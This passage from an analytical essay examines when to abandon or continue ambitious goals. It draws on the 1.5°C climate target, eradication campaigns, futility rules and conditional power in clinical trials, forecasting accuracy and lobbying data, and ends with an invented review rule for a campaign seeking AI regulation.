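Scientists argued about this long before UNEP's announcement. Some thought optimism about 1.5°C gave people false hope and might even delay emissions cuts. According to Scientific American, others feared that giving up the target too early would discourage climate action and leave people unsure what to aim for next. Benton thought that both slogans, "alive" and "dead", might be missing the point (*Whether 1.5°C is 'alive' or 'dead', a new climate plan*, 2023).

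The best practical argument for admitting that the 1.5°C target is lost is that it helps with adaptation, the work of preparing for a warmer climate. A coastal city that plans for only 1.5°C of warming may build its flood defences too low. Its engineers need to know how much warming is likely, even if the mayor is campaigning for deeper emissions cuts.

The main argument against shifting effort to adaptation is that it could take money and attention away from cutting emissions. *1.5C dead or alive* (2023) calls this a "doom loop", in which damage from warming uses up resources that could have prevented more warming, leading to further damage. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), the research group Climate Analytics accepted that the world would exceed 1.5°C, but objected that UNEP had mentioned phasing out fossil fuels only once and overemphasised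 adaptation. Earlier that year, Climate Analytics (2026) criticised advice that Europe prepare for 2.8–3.3°C, because journalists took it to mean that such warming was certain.

This worry about how people hear a forecast is reasonable, and the response to the 1969 malaria decision shows that it can happen. But it doesn't justify giving the city's engineers the wrong temperature. UNEP can tell the engineers what to prepare for and tell governments how much warming they could still avoid. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, linked the two in Renewable Matter's *UNEP*, warning that if emissions fall too slowly, communities will no longer be able to adapt.

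Neither side has shown how much an announcement like UNEP's changes what governments do. Researchers could compare national promises and adaptation budgets before and after September 2026, though other events will affect both. Until they do, it is hard to tell whether candour about the target or continued insistence on it leads to larger emissions cuts.

### Keeping the goal and changing the method

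Smallpox teams kept their goal for ten years but changed their methods several times, partly in response to the experience with malaria. Nájera and colleagues explain that smallpox planners set out general principles and examples instead of detailed orders, and continued their research throughout. When weekly reports failed in India, managers there could replace them with house-to-house searches. Malaria programme managers had much less freedom to respond when mosquitoes stopped resting on sprayed walls.

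Changing the method is not always enough. The polio campaign intensified its work after each missed deadline and changed its vaccine, but its teams still could not detect most infections. Supporters may also use each new method as a reason to continue indefinitely. The change in India produced results within two years, which made it easier to justify than a new plan whose benefits are always expected after the next deadline.

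The value of partial success also depends on the goal. Governments prevent some harm with every tenth of a degree of warming they avoid, so 1.7°C is better than 1.8°C even though both exceed the limit. Reducing polio cases also prevents harm, but much of the financial benefit of eradication comes only after the last case. A country with a handful of cases nearby has to keep vaccinating nearly everyone, whereas the world could stop routine smallpox vaccination once the disease was eradicated. If eradication looks out of reach, the financial case for pursuing it is therefore weaker than the case for continuing to limit warming after missing a climate target.

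Even partial success may not justify a campaign if the money could have done more elsewhere. The malaria programme greatly reduced the area where people caught the disease, but mostly in places that already had good control programmes. Some of those places might have eliminated malaria anyway. Judging the target fairly would require comparing the results with what steady funding for control could have achieved.

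### The successes people remember

Supporters of ambitious goals mention the eradication of smallpox much more often than the failed campaigns against hookworm and yaws. This can lead them to badly overestimate the odds of success. Suppose ten of 70 ambitious campaigns succeed. If people remember all ten successes but only six of the 60 failures, they will think that such campaigns succeed 63% of the time, when the true figure is 14%.

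One success in seven campaigns is only a rough guide to the chance of eradicating a disease, because the campaigns against polio and guinea worm are still under way and may yet succeed. The estimate should also be higher for a disease with an obvious rash and a good vaccine than for one with neither.

The record can be biased towards failure too, because it leaves out campaigns that nobody tried. If three delegates had changed their votes in 1966, the smallpox plan would have failed in the Assembly. Doctors would probably have continued to control the disease country by country, and Candau's belief that eradication was impossible would have looked correct.

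## Stopping rules and tests of feasibility judgements

People who run a long campaign, such as the one against polio, tend to argue about giving up only after it is in trouble, when its supporters have spent years on it and its critics have lost patience. Researchers who run clinical trials have this argument before they enrol the first patient, and they write down a stopping rule, which is a condition under which the trial will end early. A common reason for stopping is futility, meaning that the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. By the standard in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, a good futility rule often stops a trial when the treatment doesn't work and rarely stops one when it does.

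### Conditional power

Researchers often base a futility rule on conditional power, the probability that a trial will end with a statistically significant benefit given its results so far. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, derive the formula:

CP = Φ((Z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

- *t* is the fraction of the planned information that researchers have collected, from 0 to 1. In a simple trial, this is the share of patients whose results are in.
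- *Z* is the benefit seen so far divided by its standard error. Zero means no difference between the treatment and the control.
- *θ* is the value of Z that researchers expect at the end of the trial, under some assumption about how well the treatment works.
- 1.96 is the final Z that counts as statistically significant.
- Φ turns the result into a probability. Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

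Z√t is the progress made so far, and θ(1 − t) is the progress expected from the rest of the trial. Subtracting 1.96 from their sum gives the margin by which the trial is expected to succeed or fail, and dividing by √(1 − t) compares that margin with the chance variation still to come.

Suppose a trial is halfway through, so t = 0.5, and Z is 0.5. Its designers gave it a 90% chance of detecting the effect they hoped for, so θ is 3.24 if that effect is real. The numerator is then 0.35 + 1.62 − 1.96, or about 0.01, and conditional power is 51%. But if the present trend continues, θ is Z/√t, or 0.71. The numerator is then −1.25, and conditional power is 4%.

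| Assumption about the remaining patients | θ | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment works as well as the designers hoped | 3.24 | 51% |
| It works half-way between the hope and the trend | 1.97 | 19% |
| The present trend continues | 0.71 | 4% |

Trials with such a rule usually stop when conditional power drops below 20% or some lower figure. Two researchers with the same data can reach opposite decisions if they assume different results for the rest of the trial. People often disagree about a struggling campaign for the same reason. The critic expects last year's results to continue, while the supporter assumes that the remaining years will go as originally planned. They could argue about last year's results indefinitely without noticing that they disagree about the remaining years.

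Ortega‐Villa and colleagues want the main calculation of conditional power to use the designers' original assumption, because early results vary widely. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a treatment that works. If researchers check the data six times and stop whenever conditional power under the present trend is below 20%, they will miss a working treatment 31% of the time instead of 10%. If they use the original assumption with the same threshold, they will miss it at most 12.5% of the time, however often they check.

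*A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* found that researchers who use the original assumption are slower to stop a trial when the treatment does nothing. If they instead assumed that the present trend would continue, they could sometimes stop such a trial after 20–30% of its planned length. The choice of assumption depends on whether it would be worse to lose a good treatment or to keep testing a useless one.

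A related measure, reverse conditional power, avoids the choice. It is how often a trial that only just succeeds would have looked at least this bad at the same point. In the example, that is about 10%. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest stopping at 2.5% or less, so this trial would continue. A funder could similarly ask how many of the campaigns that eventually succeeded looked this bad at the same stage. The smallpox programme would count as one, since it had made little progress by 1966.

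### A cancer trial that stopped too soon

Researchers on a lung cancer trial called LUME-Lung 2 made the mistake and later discovered it. The trial tested whether adding the drug nintedanib to standard chemotherapy delayed tumour growth. Their guideline was to consider stopping if conditional power under the present trend fell below 20%. In March 2011, about halfway through, it was 10%, and the trial's monitoring board recommended that they stop enrolling patients.

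They stopped, but they kept following the 713 patients who had already joined. In July 2012 the results showed a statistically significant benefit, with a 17% lower rate of cancer progression or death on the drug. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power under the original assumption had been 62% at the time of the decision, far from the threshold. Chance probably played a part, and so did a difference in measurement, since the halfway check used the treating doctors' assessments and the final analysis used a central review.

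Ortega‐Villa and colleagues also separate two kinds of futility. In a trial of blood thinners for outpatients with COVID-19, researchers expected 4–8% of untreated patients to suffer a serious event. Only five of the 558 patients who had started treatment had suffered one, so the trial could not have shown whether the drugs worked. A trial of an HIV vaccine in more than 5,000 people did give a clear answer. The vaccine was only 6% effective, which is hard to tell from zero.

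A campaign can fail because senators oppose its bill or because it is badly run. If its staff met 40 senators and all 40 refused to back the bill, the failure is some evidence that the Senate won't act. If the campaign never managed to hire a lobbyist and met only three senators, the failure mainly shows that it was badly run, and a critic would be wrong to cite it as evidence about the Senate.

Even in medicine, people often declare futility without giving their reasons. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that about two-thirds of the studies it covered claimed futility without any statistical details. Eleven reported conditional power, and only two of those stated their assumptions about the remaining patients.

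### A hundred failures in a row

Doctors treating individual patients have no interim analysis, so some have looked for a simpler rule. In 1990 the physician Lawrence Schneiderman and his colleagues proposed that doctors regard a treatment as futile if it had failed in the last 100 cases.

This is easy to check, but 100 failures do not mean that the treatment never works. If it works for a proportion *p* of patients, the chance of 100 straight failures is (1 − p)<sup>100</sup>. That chance is 4.8% for a treatment that works 3% of the time, and 37% for one that works 1% of the time. The table gives the highest success rate that would still produce an unbroken run of failures one time in 20.

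| Failures in a row | Success rate they still allow |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

A 3% chance of living may be worth a painful treatment to one patient and not to another, so other doctors objected that nobody can call a treatment futile without asking what the patient wants. Similarly, a 3% chance of an AI treaty could justify a lot of work.

Nobody has a record of 100 campaigns for AI treaties. A critic might have records of ten loosely similar campaigns, such as those for other arms agreements. If all ten had failed, the true success rate could still be one in four, even before allowing for how those campaigns differed from a campaign for an AI treaty.

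### Why people continue too long or stop too early

People keep bad plans going partly because they expected too much at the start. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this optimism the planning fallacy and attributed it to forecasting from the plan itself instead of from how similar efforts turned out. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, and took 56.

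Sunk costs, which cannot be recovered, make it harder to stop later. In a 1985 experiment, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although everyone held the same ticket.

Suppose a campaign has spent $4 million and asks its funder for another $1 million. The $4 million is gone whatever she decides, so it matters only through what it bought, such as a draft bill and good relations with a dozen senators, which might make the next million more effective. She could ask whether a new funder, with no past grants to defend, would pay for the next year.

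The opposite mistake is to stop a good plan at the first difficulty. Suppose half of all campaigns are promising and the other half are hopeless, and that each year a promising campaign has a 40% chance of finding its first Senate sponsor for a bill, while a hopeless one has a 5% chance.

| Years without a sponsor | Chance that the campaign is promising | Promising campaigns lost by stopping here |
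|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 60% |
| 2 | 29% | 36% |
| 3 | 20% | 22% |

A funder who drops each campaign after one bad year loses most of the promising ones. If she waits three years, she loses fewer, but she also funds most of the hopeless ones for three years.

The dispute over slowing AI provides a possible example. In 2023, a funder could have agreed to support a campaign for a slowdown until the end of 2025, and to stop then unless the head of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had called for the whole industry to slow down. She would have stopped about nine months before all three called for a slowdown. Amodei attributed his change of mind to AI progress and the incident at OpenAI, so stopping might not have changed what he said, but one fewer group would have been ready to make use of his statement.

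### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating obstacles could be useful. In 1967, after studying 11 large development projects, he argued that people start big projects because they don't know how hard they will be. Once they are committed and run into trouble, they find solutions they would not have thought of beforehand. He called this the principle of the hiding hand. One of his cases was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, where the managers found other supplies after the bamboo it depended on flowered and died. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) quotes his remark that people are "tricked" into such projects, which he considered fortunate.

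If Hirschman is right, a careful forecast can do harm by stopping people from starting something they would have succeeded at. A supporter of an AI treaty could argue that diplomats will solve the problem of inspections once they have to, just as the managers found new bamboo.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested this in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), using data on 2,062 infrastructure projects. They reasoned that if creativity usually more than makes up for unexpected costs, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs exceed theirs. Flyvbjerg's reply to critics, *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), reports that 80% of projects did not fit Hirschman's pattern. Costs were typically higher than planned, and benefits lower.

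The test used benefits from only a project's first year, and a railway may take much longer to attract passengers. The data also cover only projects that somebody started, so they can't show how many good ones an honest forecast would have prevented. But Flyvbjerg was mainly testing Hirschman's claim that the hiding hand is typical, and finding it in one project in five is strong evidence that it isn't. Someone who expects the hiding hand to rescue her treaty needs a reason to think her case is an exception.

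Flyvbjerg also blames some bad forecasts on strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs to get a project approved. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* mentions Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, in connection with the idea that the first budget for a civic project is "really just a down payment". A funder should therefore get a second estimate of a campaign's chances from someone who doesn't work for the campaign.

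### How often lobbying changes a policy

The natural starting point for that estimate is how often similar campaigns succeed. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues' *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) has unusually good evidence on this. They chose active lobbying organisations at random and asked a lobbyist at each for the last issue to cross their desk, whereas most research on lobbying looks at famous cases. This gave them 98 issues. They followed each for about four years and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials.

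Policy did not change at all on almost seven issues in ten in the first two years, and after four years it still had not changed on six in ten. Defending an existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. Money was a weak predictor of success, partly because wealthy groups often opposed one another.

According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60% of recent lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. This is slightly misleading, since many of the lobbyists wanted policy to stay the same and succeeded when it did.

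Several of these findings bear on when to stop:

- Roughly a quarter of the changes came in the second two years. A funder who stopped after two years would have missed them.
- Most campaigns were long. Lobbying continued for at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues.
- When policy did change, the change was more than twice as likely to be large as modest. A campaign can therefore go from no visible progress to most of what it wanted, and small legislative victories along the way are a poor measure of how close it is.

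A 40% chance, the share of issues on which policy changed, is too high a starting estimate for a law that would limit AI development. The sample included many minor matters, such as how much the government pays clinical social workers in nursing homes, and laws that Congress had to renew. A binding limit would be new, and some of the world's richest companies might oppose it. But an estimate of 1% would also need a good explanation, because it is so far below the overall rate.

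### How accurate such forecasts are

A stopping rule that uses probabilities is useful only if people can estimate them reasonably well. Open Philanthropy has tested how well its own staff do this. They often predict the results of grants, for example by giving a 70% chance that the recipient will open offices in two more countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed 743 of these predictions that staff had scored as true or false.

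He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Their probabilities were mostly about right on average, but the staff were not good at telling which grants would meet their goals.

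They did worst when they were nearly certain an event would happen. Events they considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of these. Events they considered about 6% likely happened 12% of the time. If that underestimate is typical, critics who give a plan a very low chance may be somewhat too pessimistic.

Staff usually scored their own predictions, and hundreds were overdue for scoring, so the true record may be worse. They made most of the predictions in only seconds or minutes. GiveWell did a similar exercise with its grants and describes its score as reasonable, although only 198 of its 660 forecasts from 2021–2023 had results by then.

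Forecasts about AI itself have been further off. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers to the first 38 questions to come due with what happened. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

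The forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated climate technology. Experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines removed about 10,000. So the forecasters were not simply too cautious about technology in general, and making every forecast bolder would not be the way to correct their AI forecasts.

Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was considerably better than a typical individual's. A funder who wants to estimate a campaign's chances should therefore ask several people separately and take the median answer.

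People who were accurate about the next few years did not consistently hold any particular view about long-term risk, which is the most discouraging finding for disputes about AI plans. A good record on short-term questions is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's estimate of takeover risk.

### Forecasts about AI treaties and laws

In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 17% chance that the US and China would both belong to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). About eight months earlier, forecasters on another Metaculus question had given a 35% chance that both would sign one by then (*Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*). Events between the two forecasts may explain some of the gap. The small difference in wording could also matter a great deal, because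 a government can sign a treaty and never ratify it.

The forecasts whose deadlines have passed were mostly right, but they were also easy:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An American–Chinese treaty before 2025 | 1% | None |
| A federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 | 5% | Congress passed no general AI law |
| The Senate passes a ban on state AI rules in a budget bill before 2026 | 3% | The Senate removed the ban from its bill, 99 votes to 1 |

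The 5% forecast appears beside Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025). The last forecast, 3%, comes from Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), and State of AI Report's *federal vs state ai regulation* gives the vote. The 3% had not changed for a month, so forecasters may have settled on it after the senators voted, in which case it is not evidence of foresight.

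Anyone can build a good record by predicting that governments will not do something unusual this year. If no treaty appears, a 1% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a 10% forecast gets 0.01. Both scores are excellent, although the second forecaster thinks a treaty is ten times as likely. Years of such scores are little help in judging whether 17% or 35% was the better estimate for 2030.

Harder questions take longer to settle. In November 2025, traders on the small prediction market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave a 38% chance that Congress would pass a law overriding state AI rules. That question still had a month to run in early December 2026. The forecast that gave a 35% chance of the United States requiring safety checks on AI models runs until January 2029.

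Vague forecasts may never be settled. When Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts of ten years or more, he found that many were too imprecise to judge. Recent events would cause the same difficulty for a loosely worded campaign goal:

- "The US and China reach an agreement on AI." Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".
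- "Governments adopt a binding AI treaty." The Council of Europe opened one for signature in 2024. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it creates no duties directed at general-purpose AI models, the kind that worry most people who want a pause.
- "A state passes an AI safety law." Illinois did so in July 2026, requiring outside audits of AI models. But as Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, notes, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill, so its success is weak evidence about a law that they would oppose.
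- "An AI safety bill gains support from both parties." That September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce one within about a week. A supporter could have counted this as progress already, and a sceptic could have waited for a vote.

### Forecasts that nobody tests

Wording a feasibility judgement carefully doesn't help to test it if nobody carries out the plan. A funder who stops paying for a campaign because she expects it to fail usually never finds out whether she was right.

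| | The campaign would have succeeded | The campaign would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| She continues | She sees it succeed | She sees it fail |
| She stops | She doesn't find out | She doesn't find out |

Suppose a funder drops 50 campaigns because she gives each a 5% chance of success, when the true chance is 20%. She has lost about ten successes, but her records show no mistakes. A more hopeful funder who continues with 50 similar campaigns will see about 40 of them fail. The pessimist therefore looks like the better judge. Doctors who withdraw life support early can look like good judges in the same way.

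One remedy is to keep measuring after stopping. The LUME-Lung 2 researchers discovered their mistake only because they continued to follow their patients. A funder can check whether a campaign she dropped found other money and what it then achieved. Campaigns that find other money are probably better than average, so their success would not prove she was wrong about the rest.

She could also pick ten of the 50 at random and fund them anyway. If her 5% estimate is right, there is a 60% chance that none succeeds and only a 1% chance that three or more do. If the true chance is 20%, those figures are 11% and 32%. But this test requires many similar campaigns, and there will never be 50 separate attempts at an American–Chinese treaty on AI.

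The best available way to test pessimism about a single large plan is to ask the pessimist what she expects to go wrong first, then check whether it does. If she thinks a treaty will fail because no Republican senator will support it, the campaign can find out within a year or two whether she is right about that. If several Republicans do support it, she should raise her estimate of the treaty's chances, even if she still expects it to fail at a later step.

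### A sample review rule

The rule below is for an imaginary campaign to persuade Congress to let a regulator stop the training of a dangerous AI model. All the figures are invented, and a real funder would need to replace them with her own.

The funder thinks there is a 50% chance that the campaign is promising and a 50% chance that it is hopeless. If it is promising, another $6 million over two years would raise the chance of the law by ten percentage points. If it is hopeless, the money would achieve nothing. The law would reduce takeover risk by two percentage points. Her best alternative is to spend the $6 million on inspection trials for hidden AI chips, which she thinks would reduce the risk by 0.06 points. If *p* is the chance that the campaign is promising, continuing is worth

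p × 0.10 × 2 = 0.2p points

This is more than 0.06 as long as *p* is above 30%. In January 2027 she and the campaign agree to the following terms:

1. By 31 December 2027, at least three senators from each party will have sponsored a bill that gives a regulator this power. The chance of this is 60% if the campaign is promising and 30% if it is hopeless.
2. By 30 September 2028, at least eight of 20 named lawmakers will have said publicly that they would vote for the power. The chance is 50% if the campaign is promising and 15% if it is hopeless. The list includes only lawmakers who have not yet taken a position.
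3. Someone who works for neither side decides whether the campaign has met each milestone.
4. If the campaign misses both, funding ends within six months and the money goes to the inspection trials. A research group has already agreed to run them.
5. If staff have met fewer than 15 of the 20 lawmakers by June 2028, the second milestone moves back once, by six months, and the funder reviews how the campaign is run.
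6. If there is good evidence that the campaign is making AI development more dangerous, the funder can stop at any time.
7. For two years after stopping, the funder pays a part-time employee to keep the draft bill up to date and to record what the 20 lawmakers say and do.
8. Funding resumes if three senators from each party sponsor such a bill, or if a committee of either house schedules a vote on one, during those two years.

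The probabilities in the first two terms determine how much each result should change the funder's mind, if the two milestones are otherwise independent.

| Result by September 2028 | Chance that the campaign is promising | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both milestones | 87% | Continue |
| Meets only the second | 66% | Continue |
| Meets only the first | 54% | Continue |
| Misses both | 25% | Stop |

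Missing the first milestone lowers the estimate only to 36%, so the campaign continues after one bad year. The rule would end 20% of promising campaigns and 60% of hopeless ones. If the funder stopped after the first miss, she would end 70% of the hopeless campaigns and save some money sooner, but she would also end 40% of the promising ones, twice as many as under the rule.

The fifth term is there because time alone is not evidence. In a clinical trial, *t* measures information, so a month in which no patient joins adds nothing to it. Similarly, a month in which nobody talks to a lawmaker provides no evidence about what lawmakers will accept.

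Staff might still chase the milestones at the expense of passing the law, for example by winning over eight lawmakers with no influence. Agreeing beforehand on which lawmakers count makes this harder. The funder may also be tempted to relax the terms when a deadline approaches and she likes the people involved. She can guard against this by allowing changes only before anyone knows the result, as trial designers do when they put their rules in the protocol.

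The seventh and eighth terms cost little compared with the campaign, and without them the funder would learn little about her own judgement. If six senators sponsor the bill a year after she stops, she can return with the draft ready and should trust her next forecast of failure a little less. If none does, that is some evidence that she was right to stop, but it is weaker than it looks because the campaign that might have persuaded them had ended.
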